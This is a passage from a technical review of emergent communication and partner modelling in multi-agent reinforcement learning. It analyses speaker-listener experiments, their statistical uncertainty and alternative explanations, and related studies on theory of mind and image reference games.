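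Each listener had to understand two speakers and had no memory to help it tell them apart. If one speaker used symbol 4 for red and the other used it for green, the listener would fail with one of them. Suppose each speaker uses a different symbol for each colour, chosen at random from seven. The two speakers then avoid using the same symbol for different colours in 73 of 210 cases, or about 35%, if we ignore the blocked places. On that estimate, about 10 of the 28 listeners had compatible speakers. Selecting the 14 listeners with the highest rewards would tend to keep these and drop the others.

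A listener with compatible teachers may also understand two different symbols for the same colour, which gives a new speaker more ways to succeed. Every original speaker taught two listeners, so if the pairing was random, a test listener had about a 40% chance of sharing a teacher with at least one of the six training listeners. Some test listeners may therefore have known a code that the new speaker had already practised, even though it had never met them.

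All this makes the test easier for a plain speaker and leaves less for an embedding to add. With listeners whose codes conflicted more, the gain could have been larger. But the failed attempt with all 28 listeners suggests that it might also have disappeared. A speaker with perfect information about its listener could use a different code for each of the 28, however much the codes conflicted. Either the embeddings didn't contain enough of this information, or the speaker couldn't learn to use it. (Some of the 28 may also have been too poorly trained for any speaker to guide.)

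### How certain is the gain?

Grover and colleagues give no error ranges for these rewards. The number of listeners and training runs is more of a concern than the number of episodes. With only four test listeners, an average gain of 1.79 could support quite different conclusions about adaptation, because the speaker might have done 1.79 points better with each listener, or 7.16 points better with one and no better with the other three.

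Results on this task can vary a lot between training runs. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary speaker-listener pairs with nine methods, five times each. For MADDPG, the 95% confidence interval around the average was ±1.73 points when the agents shared network parameters and ±0.73 when they didn't.

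If each average in the 2018 experiment were uncertain by ±0.73, the difference between two of them would be uncertain by about ±1.0, and a gain of 1.79 would exceed that. If each were uncertain by ±1.73, the difference would be uncertain by about ±2.4, and the gain could be due to chance. Neither figure applies exactly, because fixed listeners should make training more stable, while testing on four listeners the speaker has never met adds a source of variation that the benchmark lacks.

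All three kinds of embedding beat the plain speaker, which is somewhat reassuring, but the comparisons aren't independent because they all use the same plain-speaker result. If the plain speaker's five runs happened to go badly, all three gains would look too large.

The ranking among the embeddings is even less certain. The identification embeddings separated listeners slightly better than the hybrid ones, yet the speaker with hybrid embeddings earned 0.48 points more. This could mean that knowing how a listener behaves helps a speaker more than knowing which listener it is, as the opening example suggests. But the difference is too small to establish that without error ranges.

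### New to the speaker, but perhaps not to the encoder

The speaker never trained with the four test listeners, but the encoder that produced their embeddings may have. Grover and colleagues don't specify which listeners the encoder trained on for this experiment.

If the researchers used the encoder from the weak generalisation test, it was trained on all 28 listeners, including these four. The encoder from the strong test was trained on only 14, but those aren't necessarily the 14 that the researchers kept for the speaker. If they drew the encoder's 14 at random from the 28, it would include two of the four test listeners on average, with only about a 5% chance of including none.

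This matters because the encoder was much better at telling apart listeners it was trained on than unseen ones. If it was trained on the test listeners, the experiment shows that a speaker can use good descriptions of listeners it hasn't met. Otherwise, the speaker succeeded with much poorer descriptions, which would be a more impressive result.

Even the stricter version would require a few recorded episodes of each new agent for the encoder, so the agents would not be complete strangers. In their companion paper, Grover and colleagues compare this use of a few episodes to learning from a few examples.

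In the wrestling task, Grover and colleagues computed embeddings either from earlier matches among the existing agents ("offline") or from a previous episode with the agent in training ("online"). They describe the speaker's embeddings as online, so a speaker would learn about a listener from an episode in which it had spoken to that listener.

In the opening example, one such episode was enough to get two thirds of the next targets right. A real listener reveals less, because its code may not be one-to-one and the encoder has to compress the episode into five numbers. The task is also harder if the new speaker sends messages that the encoder rarely saw in training. In the wrestling task, offline embeddings worked better than online ones, and the researchers suspect that the encoder couldn't fully handle the differences between matches with the new agent and matches among the existing agents.

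### What counts as a message, and what is a point worth?

The form of the speaker's message is ambiguous, which affects how to read the result. The main text describes a "fixed length binary message", which suggests seven bits. The appendix lists a discrete action space with seven dimensions for the speaker, which suggests a choice of one symbol out of seven. The listener's 15 input numbers fit either reading, since both add seven numbers to the eight for its velocity and the landmark positions.

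Seven free bits would allow 2⁷ = 128 messages. Blocking one bit would leave 64 and blocking two would leave 32, whereas blocking one or two of seven symbols would leave six or five. A plain speaker would also have a much better chance of finding one code for everyone. If each listener assigned each of 128 messages to a landmark at random, the best message for a colour would work for 5.1 of six training listeners on average, or 84%. With seven messages it was 60%. The equal training rewards would then be much less surprising. (Real listeners probably treat similar bit patterns alike, so the true figure would be lower than 84%.)

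The reward is unclear too. Grover and colleagues describe it as the listener's distance from the target after a fixed time. An average final distance of 11.66 would put the listener far outside the starting square, whose diagonal is 2.83, so the figures are more likely totals over the 25 steps of an episode. In the Farama Foundation's code, the reward at each step is the negative of the squared distance.

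The benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues gives a rough scale for such totals. In 25-step episodes, the best method in their main comparison reached −10.68, MADDPG reached −13.56, and the worst reached −30.40. They describe a return of around −17 as a suboptimal solution in which training can get stuck.

If the 2018 totals are on the same scale, every speaker came close to the best possible result with its training listeners, and the test rewards, between −17.20 and −18.99, are similar to those of a pair stuck in the suboptimal solution. The plain speaker would then still be quite useful to new listeners, which fits the idea that the listeners' codes overlapped.

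This picture would change if the 2018 figures count the squared distance only once per step. On that scale, a listener that sits at the midpoint of the landmarks loses 4/9 of a point per step, or 11.1 points over 25 steps, so −11.66 would be a mediocre result, and no code would have worked well for the six training listeners. But if the benchmark also counted the distance once, its best pairs would do little better than a listener that ignores all messages, which is implausible. The benchmark totals probably add the identical rewards of both agents, which doubles them, and the 2018 totals may do the same.

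The gain as a share of the gap doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would double both the gain of 1.79 and the gap of 7.33, so the embeddings would still recover about a quarter of the gap.

### Wrong embeddings in the wrestling task

If a speaker uses its listener's embedding, replacing it with another listener's should make the speaker perform worse. Grover and colleagues report this kind of test only for RoboSumo, their wrestling task.

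There they trained a new wrestler against five existing opponents and tested it on five others. One version received a 100-number embedding of its opponent, and the plain version had a network of the same size but no embedding. They trained each version three times. All versions won almost every match against the training opponents, but those with embeddings won more often against the new ones.

The researchers then replaced the correct embedding with either zeros or the embedding of another opponent chosen at random. Both lowered the win rate, and the zeros lowered it most. The drop with zeros is weak evidence that the wrestler relied on information about its specific opponent. As the researchers point out, a network may behave badly simply because it has never received such an input. Another opponent's embedding is a more familiar kind of input, so the drop it caused is better evidence.

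In another test, the new wrestlers fought one another. The wrestler with hybrid embeddings beat the plain one in 67% of matches, while the plain one won 32% in the reverse comparison. This is clearer evidence than the speaker's rewards, because the encoder had certainly never seen any of these wrestlers. The hybrid wrestler's advantage was smaller against wrestlers with other embeddings (61% against imitation and 57% against identification).

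These results may not apply to speakers. A wrestler observes its opponent's position throughout a match and can react to its moves. The speaker observes only a colour, so the embedding is its only source of information about the listener. A speaker might therefore depend on the embedding more than a wrestler does, but testing this requires a swap.

### Other ways an embedding could help

Higher reward with new listeners doesn't show that the speaker changed its messages to suit them. Grover and colleagues didn't analyse the messages, and several other explanations would fit the same results.

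The embedding could act as noise, because it varies between episodes with the same listener, especially when the encoder has little information about that listener. Adding noise during training can stop a network from fitting its training cases too closely. The speaker might then learn one code that suits more listeners and use it with all of them.

Noise could also lead the speaker to hedge by switching symbols at random during an episode when it cannot predict how its listener will interpret them. A listener without memory would then push towards one landmark after another and probably end up hovering between them. On average, a listener that follows an unfamiliar speaker's code loses about twice as much as one that waits in the middle. A speaker that mixes its symbols more could therefore do better with new listeners without having any information about them.

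The extra inputs might also have helped by making the network larger or easier to train. Grover and colleagues controlled for network size in the wrestling comparison but don't mention doing so for the speaker. The nearly identical training rewards are evidence against a general advantage in learning, but not against one that appears only with new listeners.

Grover and colleagues compute the embedding from a past episode, and the software draws a new target and layout for each episode, so the result can't be due to the embedding revealing the answer. An embedding from the current episode could reveal where the landmarks are or how the listener is moving.

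Adaptation is easy to check because the speaker's input is so small. For a given embedding, its whole behaviour consists of three sets of symbol probabilities, one for each colour. Each of the four test listeners has one embedding, so there are 12 sets to compare. If the speaker uses the same symbols for red with all four listeners, it isn't adapting. In the opening example, an informed speaker uses each symbol for red with two of the six listeners, so the symbol for red carries log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of information about the listener, compared with 0 bits for a speaker with a fixed code.

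A speaker that sends different symbols to different listeners could still be sending the wrong ones. To test this, the listeners' embeddings could be swapped, so that each of four test listeners is paired with each of the four embeddings. Four of the 16 pairings would be correct, and an adapting speaker should earn more reward in those than in the other 12. If the reward were about the same in all 16, knowledge of the individual listener couldn't explain the gain.

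It would also help to train a speaker from the start with embeddings of randomly chosen listeners. This speaker would have the same network size and the same noisy inputs, but no useful information about its partner. A speaker with correct embeddings would have to beat it, not just the plain speaker, to show that the information itself helps.

### Later tests

No one appears to have published a replication of the speaker test. The embedding method is still in use, and Wang and colleagues included the hybrid objective in their 2026 work on two-player games, but that study has no speaker.

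The closest reuse is the role-reversed experiment by Papoudakis and Albrecht, in which the listener did poorly with new speakers. Those results are discouraging, but they don't directly contradict the 2018 result. Papoudakis and Albrecht trained with five partners instead of six and tuned all their methods for reward with familiar partners, whereas Grover and colleagues chose their speakers by how well they did with a separate set of validation listeners, which favours speakers that generalise. The 2020 comparison also has no listener without embeddings, so it can't show whether the embeddings helped. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht later objected, in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), that such methods assume either access to the partner's observations and actions even after training or tasks in which everything is visible.

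*ToMCAT* (2025), a system for agents that work in teams, was tested with unknown teammates. In one experiment, the agent starts with no recordings of its teammate and computes an embedding from the first 100 steps of the episode. It did better on average than an agent without the embedding, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The speaker test also showed a better average but was inconclusive. The *ToMCAT* researchers suggest training with varying amounts of past data, including none, to make the agent more robust.

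The adaptation could also happen on the listener's side. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) includes a population in which half the agents always speak and half always listen. In one comparison, this population succeeded 95% of the time, the same rate as a population in which every agent did both. But agreement on symbols across agents was 16% in the divided population, against 74% in the other. The speakers kept their own codes, and the listeners learned to understand each one, even with fairly small networks. Grover and colleagues' listeners had already done this on a small scale by learning from two speakers. Once the researchers held the listeners fixed, only the speaker could adapt.

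The number of training partners may also matter. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) reports that agents from larger populations produce sketches that outside groups understand better. A plain speaker trained with more than six listeners might therefore have lost less performance with new ones, and an embedding would then have helped less. The failure with all 28 listeners shows that adding partners isn't always enough, at least when their codes conflict.

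*Dreaming Of Others* (2026) outlines a test that would come closer to settling the question. Its agent would infer an embedding from a teammate's observed actions and update it during the episode. The planned experiments include the particle environments and would measure performance with unseen partners separately from improvement after a few interactions. The second measure would be particularly useful for a speaker, because a gain that grows as the speaker gathers evidence about a listener is hard to explain by a better fixed code.

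## How do agents model partners they can observe only in part?

Grover and colleagues' embeddings require records of the partner, which an agent rarely has outside an experiment. The agent has its own observations and actions, perhaps its reward, and often just one episode in which to adapt.

Agents can use a model of a partner to improve training, to choose their own movements, or to choose what to say. A speaker adapts to its listener by using the model to choose what to say, but most experiments report a single reward that also depends on how well the agents move.

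### A rough copy of the listener, used only in training

MADDPG's centralised critic needs to know what every agent would do next. Lowe and colleagues tested whether each agent could learn this instead of having access to its partners' policies. Agent i keeps an approximate copy μ̂ᵢʲ of the policy of each partner j, and training minimises

L = −E[log μ̂ᵢʲ(aⱼ | oⱼ) + λH(μ̂ᵢʲ)].

Here oⱼ and aⱼ are the partner's observation and action. The first part favours copies that give a high probability to what the partner actually did. The second part, the entropy H with a small weight of λ = 0.001, discourages overconfidence. Before each update of the critic, the copy takes one training step on the latest experiences. The copies then supply the partners' next actions in the critic's target value:

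ŷ = rᵢ + γQ′ᵢ(x′, μ̂′ᵢ¹(o′₁), …, μ′ᵢ(o′ᵢ), …, μ̂′ᵢᴺ(o′_N)).

In the speaker-listener task, the speaker's model of the listener remained fairly inaccurate. The pair still succeeded as often as pairs trained with the true policies, and learned about as quickly.

This is possible because the speaker never uses the copy when it picks a symbol. The copy only affects the critic's estimates, which only have to rank the symbols correctly. Suppose a push towards the target leads to a future reward of −4 and any other push leads to −6. The real listener pushes towards the target with probability 0.96 after the right symbol and 0.01 after a wrong one. For the copy, these probabilities are 0.60 and 0.10.

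| | Value of the right symbol | Value of a wrong symbol | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real listener | −4.08 | −5.98 | 1.90 |
| Inaccurate copy | −4.80 | −5.80 | 1.00 |

The copy roughly halves the speaker's incentive to send the right symbol, but the incentive still points the same way.

However, the copy must at least respond to messages. A symbol reaches the listener one step after the speaker sends it, and at that step the copy supplies the listener's push. If the copy ignored messages, the speaker would have nothing to learn from, just as with a deaf listener.

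The copy also needs the listener's observation as input, which the speaker doesn't have after training. The experiment therefore tests whether a partner model can support training, not whether a speaker can adapt to a listener.

### Inferring the partner from one's own experience

In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis and colleagues use the partner's records only during training. Their method, LIAM (local information agent modelling), has three parts.

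The first is an encoder with memory. At each step t it takes in the agent's own latest observation and previous action, and updates an embedding zₜ. The second is a decoder, which tries to reconstruct from zₜ what the partner is observing and doing at that moment. The two train together to minimise

L = (1/H) Σₜ [‖ô(zₜ) − oₜ‖² − log p(aₜ | zₜ)],

where H is now the number of steps, oₜ and aₜ are the partner's true observation and action, ô is the reconstructed observation, and p is the probability that the decoder gives to the action. The third part is the agent's policy, which receives the agent's own observation together with zₜ. It trains at the same time by ordinary reinforcement learning, but the reward doesn't alter the encoder. After training, the decoder is no longer needed.

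LIAM was tested in a particle world on a double speaker-listener task. Two agents move among three landmarks, and each must reach the landmark that matches its own colour, but only its partner can see that colour. Each agent observes the landmarks, its partner's position and colour, and its partner's last message, which is one of five symbols. The reward is the negative of the two agents' average distance from their landmarks.

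In this task, the partner's observation includes the agent's own colour, which is what the agent needs to know. Suppose the agent is red, which the partner observes as (1, 0, 0). A decoder with no information might output (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), for a squared error of 0.67. If it outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0), the error is only 0.02. To reach that lower error, the encoder has to learn from the agent's own experience what the partner's messages mean.

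The partner followed one of ten fixed policies. Papoudakis and colleagues wrote the partners' codes by hand and used MADDPG to train how they move in response to messages. The evaluation used new episodes but the same ten partners the agent had met in training.

Over five runs, LIAM's returns were closer to those of a version that always had the partner's records than to those of an agent without a partner model. The agent without a partner model also had a memory, so LIAM's advantage didn't come simply from remembering earlier steps. However, a simpler method that learned to identify which of the ten partners was present did almost as well as LIAM. The researchers point out that these partners are easy to tell apart because they use different symbols for the same colours.

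Removing any major part of LIAM lowered the returns. They fell when the decoder reconstructed only the partner's observations or only the partner's actions, and when the encoder received only the agent's own observations or only its own actions. They were lowest when the decoder reconstructed the agent's own experience instead of the partner's. The encoder needs the agent's actions because these include its messages, and a partner's turn to the left is informative only if the preceding message is known.

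### Finding out by talking

Papoudakis and colleagues traced one episode in which the agent was red and its partner blue. At the start, the decoder gave each colour a probability of about 0.3. By step 7 it rated blue most likely, and the agent was heading for the wrong landmark. After about ten steps, when the agent had sent several different messages and observed how its partner reacted, the decoder rated red most likely and the agent turned round. Across episodes, the decoder identified the agent's colour more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

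An agent can learn its own colour by watching how its partner responds to messages, probably because each of the ten partners combined one way of speaking with one way of listening. Once the agent has identified its partner from the partner's movements, it can also interpret that partner's messages. Sending varied messages helps the agent identify its partner, which may be why agents that chose their actions partly at random did much better than agents that always took the most probable action.

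In a further test, the researchers combined every way of speaking with every way of listening, making 100 partners, so that how a partner listened no longer revealed how it spoke. LIAM's lead over the method that identifies the partner grew considerably, but the test didn't include the versions with full records or no partner model, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit remained. The researchers again used the same partners in training and evaluation.

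An agent trained with LIAM can use its partner model to move to its own landmark sooner or to send messages that guide its partner better. Either can raise the reward, so the reward alone doesn't distinguish them. Reporting the two agents' distances to their landmarks separately would show how much each use contributed.

The method also can't help the speaker in the standard task. Papoudakis and colleagues note that the partner's actions must affect what the agent observes, or the encoder can only learn an average over all partners. The standard speaker observes only the target's colour, which the listener's actions don't affect.

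A listener in the standard task faces a related problem, because it can't tell from a symbol alone which code the speaker is using. In their earlier study, Papoudakis and Albrecht let the encoder also use the agent's own rewards. They report average returns at least as high as those of methods that had the partner's records, though the methods also differed in their learning algorithms.

In this set-up, the reward is a very strong clue to the target as well as to the partner. Suppose the red landmark is at (0, 0.8), the green at (−0.6, −0.4) and the blue at (0.6, −0.4), and the listener is at (0.2, 0). If the reward is minus the squared distance to the target, it is −0.68 for red, −0.80 for green and −0.32 for blue. The listener can therefore identify the target from one reward without any message, so a high return may not reflect a good model of the speaker. LIAM's encoder doesn't receive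 the reward.

### Choosing a landmark in a team

LIAM trains one agent among partners that don't learn, whereas Kontogiannis and colleagues train whole teams in which every agent infers what the others observe. Each agent reconstructs its teammates' observations from its own current observation, but learned weights between 0 and 1 let it disregard the parts of their observations it can't predict or doesn't need. A second critic helps set these weights to give more weight to information that matters for the reward.

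The researchers' main test in the particle world is cooperative navigation, also called Spread, in which a team of agents must cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. The method earned more reward than the alternatives with three, four, five and eight agents. It also beat a version of LIAM that the researchers adapted for teams. Because the agents send no messages in this task, these results are about how they choose movements.

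The same study reports results for "Double Speaker-Listener", but its appendix describes the ordinary task with one speaker and one listener. In the ordinary task, the speaker can't infer anything about the listener's position from the target's colour, but the listener can infer the colour from the message. For the listener, modelling the speaker's observation therefore amounts to decoding the message.

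*ToM2C* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) adds messages to cooperative navigation. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. Each agent knows where all the others are. It estimates what each teammate observes, including which landmark is closest to that teammate, and then the probability that the teammate will choose each landmark. During training, the teammates' true observations and choices serve as the correct answers for these estimates.

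Agents use these estimates to decide whom to message. An agent that messages a teammate sends its estimate of which landmarks that teammate will choose. Each agent then picks a landmark based on what it observes, what it expects the others to choose, and what the others expect of it.

At first, the agents sent messages to nearly everyone. To reduce this, the researchers compared each receiver's choice with the one it would have made without messages. If the two differed little, they trained the other agents to stop messaging that receiver in such situations. This comparison tests for positive listening and also serves as a training signal. The test is crude because it measures the combined effect of all the messages a receiver gets, so it doesn't distinguish useful senders from redundant ones.

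With seven agents in the particle world, ToM2C earned an average reward of −0.79, compared with −2.75 for MADDPG and −1.59 and −2.14 for two other methods that use messages. A system with a central coordinator did slightly better than ToM2C, at −0.61. ToM2C and the coordinator only had to choose landmarks, because a hand-written rule moved the agents there. The other three methods also had to learn how to move, so ToM2C's partner model may explain only part of its advantage over them.

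The cut in messages is easier to interpret. The number of links between agents fell from 42, the maximum possible, to 22.5. One competing method used only 14.2 links but sent much longer messages.

The clearest evidence of what the partner model added comes from a second task, in which four sensors rotate to keep five moving targets in view. This task doesn't use a particle world, and all the methods use the same rule for rotating the sensors.

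| Version of ToM2C | Targets covered |
| --- | --- |
| No partner model, no messages | 38.4% |
| Messages only | 67.7% |
| Partner model only | 71.6% |
| Both | 75.4% |

Adding either the partner model or communication on its own brought most of the improvement, so the two seem to provide much of the same information. An agent that can predict which targets its teammates will choose has less need to hear from them. The partner model alone, which helps an agent choose its own targets, added 33.2 points to the basic version. Letting agents also send their predictions added another 3.8. The model was right 80.2% of the time about whether a teammate would choose a given target, compared with 50.1% for random guesses.

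The sensors also did well in teams of other sizes, from two to ten, without further training. But the added teammates used the same networks as the original ones, so this doesn't show that the agents could adapt to partners that behave differently.

### Keeping track of what others know

A speaker may also need to know what its listener has already heard. *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) presents SymmToM, a game built around this problem. According to the *Code for Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, the game modifies OpenAI's particle environment so that agents move on a grid instead of through continuous space.

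Three or four agents each start with some pieces of information. On every turn, an agent can move one cell and say one piece it knows. Agents see the whole grid but hear only what agents in neighbouring cells say. They earn reward for exchanging pieces that are new to the receiver. An agent that has collected every piece can go to its base for a large bonus, after which it forgets what it learned from others. The agents must therefore keep track of who knows what, even though they miss many conversations.

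Sclar and colleagues gave MADDPG agents a table of who knows what, which they update by a fixed rule:

Kᵢⱼ(t) = (Fᵢⱼ or Sᵢⱼ or Kᵢⱼ(t−1)) and not (Bⱼ and Eⱼ).

Agent j knows piece i if it started with the piece (F), has just heard it (S) or knew it on the previous turn, unless the agent is at its base (B) and has all the pieces it needs to use piece i (E).

The difficulty arises in S, where an agent can see that two others are within earshot of each other but may not hear what they say. The researchers tried three solutions. A "conservative" agent assumes that nothing passed between the two. A "greedy" agent assumes that each said the piece that the fewest agents nearby knew. The third learns a probability for each piece. For example, if two nearby agents say a piece with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, a listener has heard it with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

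The table shows the average reward per agent, based on nine training runs for each learned version. The first column of figures is the average over all 12 combinations of team size, grid size and number of pieces.

| Agents | All 12 settings | 3 agents, 3 pieces, small grid | 4 agents, 12 pieces, large grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MADDPG without memory | 22.6 | 40 | 14 |
| MADDPG with a learned memory | 24.4 | 39 | 16 |
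| Table, learned probabilities | 23.2 | 41 | 15 |
| Table, conservative | 31.7 | 36 | 16 |
| Table, greedy | 32.7 | 37 | 16 |
| Told what everyone knows | 44.8 | 42 | 33 |
| Hand-written strategy | 64.0 | 39 | 99 |

Keeping track of others' knowledge helped overall. Sclar and colleagues took the best of the three table versions in each setting and found that it outperformed the agents with only a learned memory by 42% on average. But the greedy agents earned only 73% as much as agents that were told what everyone knew, and about half as much as the hand-written strategy. There was little to gain from a model of others in the easiest setting, and the table made no difference in the hardest one.

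Most of the gain came from bookkeeping that the researchers programmed in. Conservative agents, which don't guess about conversations they can't hear, did almost as well as greedy ones. The version that had to learn its guesses did no better than agents with only a learned memory. The results therefore show that information about others' knowledge is useful, but not that the agents learned to infer it.

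Agents that were told what everyone knew still did much worse than a hand-written strategy in which agents meet in the middle, share everything and then go to their bases. In the harder settings, then, learning a good strategy was at least as much of an obstacle as modelling others.

Besides measuring reward, which combines moving and speaking, Sclar and colleagues counted particular mistakes. Agents with only a learned memory visited their bases too early 41% more often than agents told what everyone knew. Conservative and greedy agents made this mistake about as often as the informed ones. When choosing what to say, agents with only a learned memory tended to repeat what their listeners already knew. Conservative agents more often tried to share a piece they didn't have, which meant they said nothing.

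The researchers also staged situations to test specific kinds of reasoning. One was meant to require second-order theory of mind, reasoning about what one agent thinks another agent thinks. All the learned versions passed 69% to 76% of the time, including the one without memory (74%), so the test probably didn't require much reasoning about others. A simpler test only required the agent to remember what it had heard, but even the agents that were told what everyone knew failed it every time on the small grid. Passing or failing such a test is therefore weak evidence about an agent's model of others.

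### Training without the partner's records

LIAM, ToM2C and the method of Kontogiannis and colleagues need a partner's records during training, though not afterwards, so they can't learn alongside a partner whose observations are private from the start.

*Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (Nomura, Aoki and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement, though not in a particle world. Two agents have to draw a looping curve together, and each perceives only part of the scene. Each agent learns to predict its own observations and to summarise the situation in a message. The agents exchange only these messages during training, which makes the messages more alike when they are about the same moment and less alike when they are about different moments.

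When an agent acts, it compares its own recent messages with its partner's and uses whichever set better explains what it has observed. When the two agents perceived different things, communicating pairs coordinated better than pairs that didn't communicate, and only a centralised version did better than both. The messages reflected the state of the scene more accurately when the agents couldn't directly access each other's internal states.

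These agents learn to describe the situation in a way that both can use. They don't predict how a particular partner will respond, so the experiment measures the value of a shared code more than the value of a partner model.

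## What do speakers say differently when listeners perceive the world differently?

Grover and colleagues measured how much reward their speaker earned with new listeners, but they didn't examine what it said to them. Several other experiments have examined the messages, but in image-reference games rather than ParticleWorld or any other navigation task. In these games, a speaker describes an image and a listener has to pick it out from a set. The results are easier to interpret because the listener's skill at moving plays no part and many of the speakers use English words.

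The listeners in these games also differ in more ways than those in ParticleWorld, who all received the same information about the landmarks and differed mainly in their codes. A speaker could adapt to a listener's code by sending symbol 3 for red instead of symbol 1. If a listener is colour-blind, no symbol for red will help, so the speaker has to adapt to the listener's perception by describing something else, such as a shape. A speaker can also adapt to shared history, for example by saying just "the dancer" once a pair has established which figure looks like one. A newcomer might not understand that, even with good eyesight and fluent English.

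### Learning what a listener understands

In *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games* (Corona, Alaniz and Akata, 2019), the speaker and the listener receive the same two images, and the speaker names one attribute from a fixed list, such as "brown back", to identify the target. The agents don't need to learn a code because all listeners recognise the attribute names, but listeners differ in how well they can judge each attribute in an image.

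An image-recognition network scores each image from 0 to 1 on every attribute. When the listener receives attribute a, it compares the two scores:

z = φₐ(target) − φₐ(other image).

If z is closer to zero than the listener's threshold for that attribute, the listener guesses. Otherwise it usually picks the image with the higher score. The threshold is low for attributes that the listener understands and high for the others.

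Suppose the target scores 0.9 for "brown back" and the other image scores 0.3, while for "duck-like shape" the scores are 0.7 and 0.4. The differences are 0.6 and 0.3, so colour is the safer choice with an unknown listener. But a colour-blind listener with a threshold of 0.8 for colours has to guess when given the colour, and is right half the time. If its threshold for shapes is 0.1, it picks the right image every time when given the shape.

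The researchers created 25 groups of 100 listeners each. Listeners in the same group tended to understand the same attributes. After each game, a network with memory receives the attribute that the speaker used, marked +1 if the listener chose correctly and −1 if it didn't. This network's state serves as an embedding of the listener. A second network uses the embedding and the differences between the two images to predict the reward for each attribute. After some practice games, the speaker always names the attribute with the highest predicted reward. This speaker learns only from its own successes and failures, whereas Grover and colleagues' encoder needed records of what the listener observed and did.

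The groups let the speaker draw conclusions about attributes it hasn't tried. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of listener, each of which guesses on one type of attribute (colour, shape, size, pattern or length) and is always right about the rest. One wrong answer to "brown back" shows that the listener is colour-blind, so the speaker should avoid "orange legs" too. A right answer is less informative because a colour-blind listener would guess correctly half the time. It lowers the probability of colour-blindness only from 1/5 to 1/9.

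For comparison, Corona and colleagues trained a speaker that always received zeros in place of the embedding. The speaker with the embedding earned more reward on all three collections of images, and its reward rose as it played more games with the same listener. A better fixed strategy can't explain this rise. The test listeners were new, but they came from the same 25 groups as the training listeners.

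The researchers also compared ways of choosing which attributes to name in the practice games. A speaker that usually named the most promising attribute and sometimes tried a random one did about as well as a speaker that had learned to choose informative attributes. Both identified what a listener didn't understand within about 20 games, at least five times faster than a speaker that practised with random attributes. They also beat a speaker that simply kept naming one attribute until the listener made a mistake, then switched to another. But that speaker ignored the images, so beating it is weak evidence that the embedding helps.

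In examples with pictures of birds, the speaker gradually mentioned colour less to a colour-blind listener. In their first game, it named colours, such as "brown back". By the tenth, it sometimes chose to mention a spotted belly rather than orange legs, and by the hundredth it almost always named shapes, patterns or other features without colour. These are selected examples, not a count of all messages, but they match what we would expect if the speaker were adapting to the listener's perception.

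In most of these tests, the speaker and the listeners used the same recognition network. When the researchers gave the speaker a different one, its reward dropped sharply, but it still did better than a speaker that named random attributes. An attribute that clearly distinguished the two images for the speaker might not distinguish them for any listener.

### One listener with colour and one without

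*Know your audience* (Singh, Ding and colleagues, 2023) trains a speaker with two listeners at once. The speaker writes a caption for an image, and both listeners try to find that image among four. Both listeners use the same pretrained model, but the second receives altered images. The reward is 1 if only the first listener succeeds, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for long captions. The researchers call this "listener subtraction". Training changes less than 0.1% of the speaker's parameters, which helps keep the captions in normal English.

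In one version, the second listener sees every image in shades of grey. The table shows how the captions changed for coloured pictures of clothing and for ordinary photographs. The gap is the first listener's success rate minus the second's, in percentage points.

| Speaker | Clothing: captions with a colour word | Clothing: captions that name the item | Clothing: gap | Photographs: captions with a colour word | Photographs: gap |
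| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 55.6% | 44.2% | 8.9 | 2.7% | 0.3 |
| Untrained, with captions that start "the color of this image is" | 90.1% | 0.0% | 17.4 | 13.5% | −1.0 |
| After training | 100.0% | 0.0% | 42.2 | 98.8% | 15.6 |

After training, the speaker might caption a photograph of a cyclist with only "a red and white". It varied the colours from image to image, so it wasn't just repeating one colour word.

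When the second listener saw blurred images instead, the captions changed in the opposite way. Blurring hides a garment's shape but leaves most of its colour, and the speaker stopped using colour words while still naming the garment. Both versions used the same clothing pictures, initial speaker and first listener. The researchers changed only what the second listener could see and one setting for how the speaker samples its words, so the second listener's perception is by far the most plausible reason for the opposite changes. This is much more direct evidence of adaptation than a higher reward. In a third version, the second listener saw only the top right quarter of each picture, and the speaker learned to describe the garment at the bottom left.

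Singh and colleagues also trained a speaker with only the first listener. With the clothing pictures, it used more colour words and named more garments correctly. With the photographs, it didn't learn to rely on colour. The extreme captions therefore came from the contrast between the two listeners.

The reward is partly competitive, which limits the comparison with ParticleWorld, where the speaker and listener share a reward. Suppose the first listener succeeds 95% of the time with the caption "yellow jacket" and the second 80%, while "yellow" gives 70% and 25%. The reward depends on the gap between the listeners, so "yellow" earns three times as much (0.45 against 0.15), even though the first listener understands it less well. Something like this happened with the photographs, where both listeners ended up far less accurate than they were before training. The speaker learned to use colour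 words because the colour-blind listener couldn't use them, whereas a speaker rewarded for helping that listener would avoid them.

The speaker also adapts only through training. It receives no description of its listeners and needs thousands of training steps for each new pair. By contrast, Corona and colleagues' speaker could adjust to a new listener within a few games without changing its network.

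*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) describes a speaker trained with a listener model that uses estimates of where people look. It was the only machine speaker in the study to identify objects mainly by their position, as people do. Its descriptions were less redundant but more often ambiguous. Another speaker did well with a machine listener but less well with people, so success with a modeled listener doesn't guarantee success with a real one.

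### A speaker that hears and a listener that sees

The agents in the experiments of Corona and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues started with a shared vocabulary. In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (Pitzer and Mihai, 2026), the agents use different senses and have to develop their own code. The speaker hears a sound that stands for one of six classes, such as a heart or a star, and the listener has to pick the matching picture. The two exchange binary messages until the listener decides to choose. In a second set-up, the listener chooses among sounds instead of pictures.

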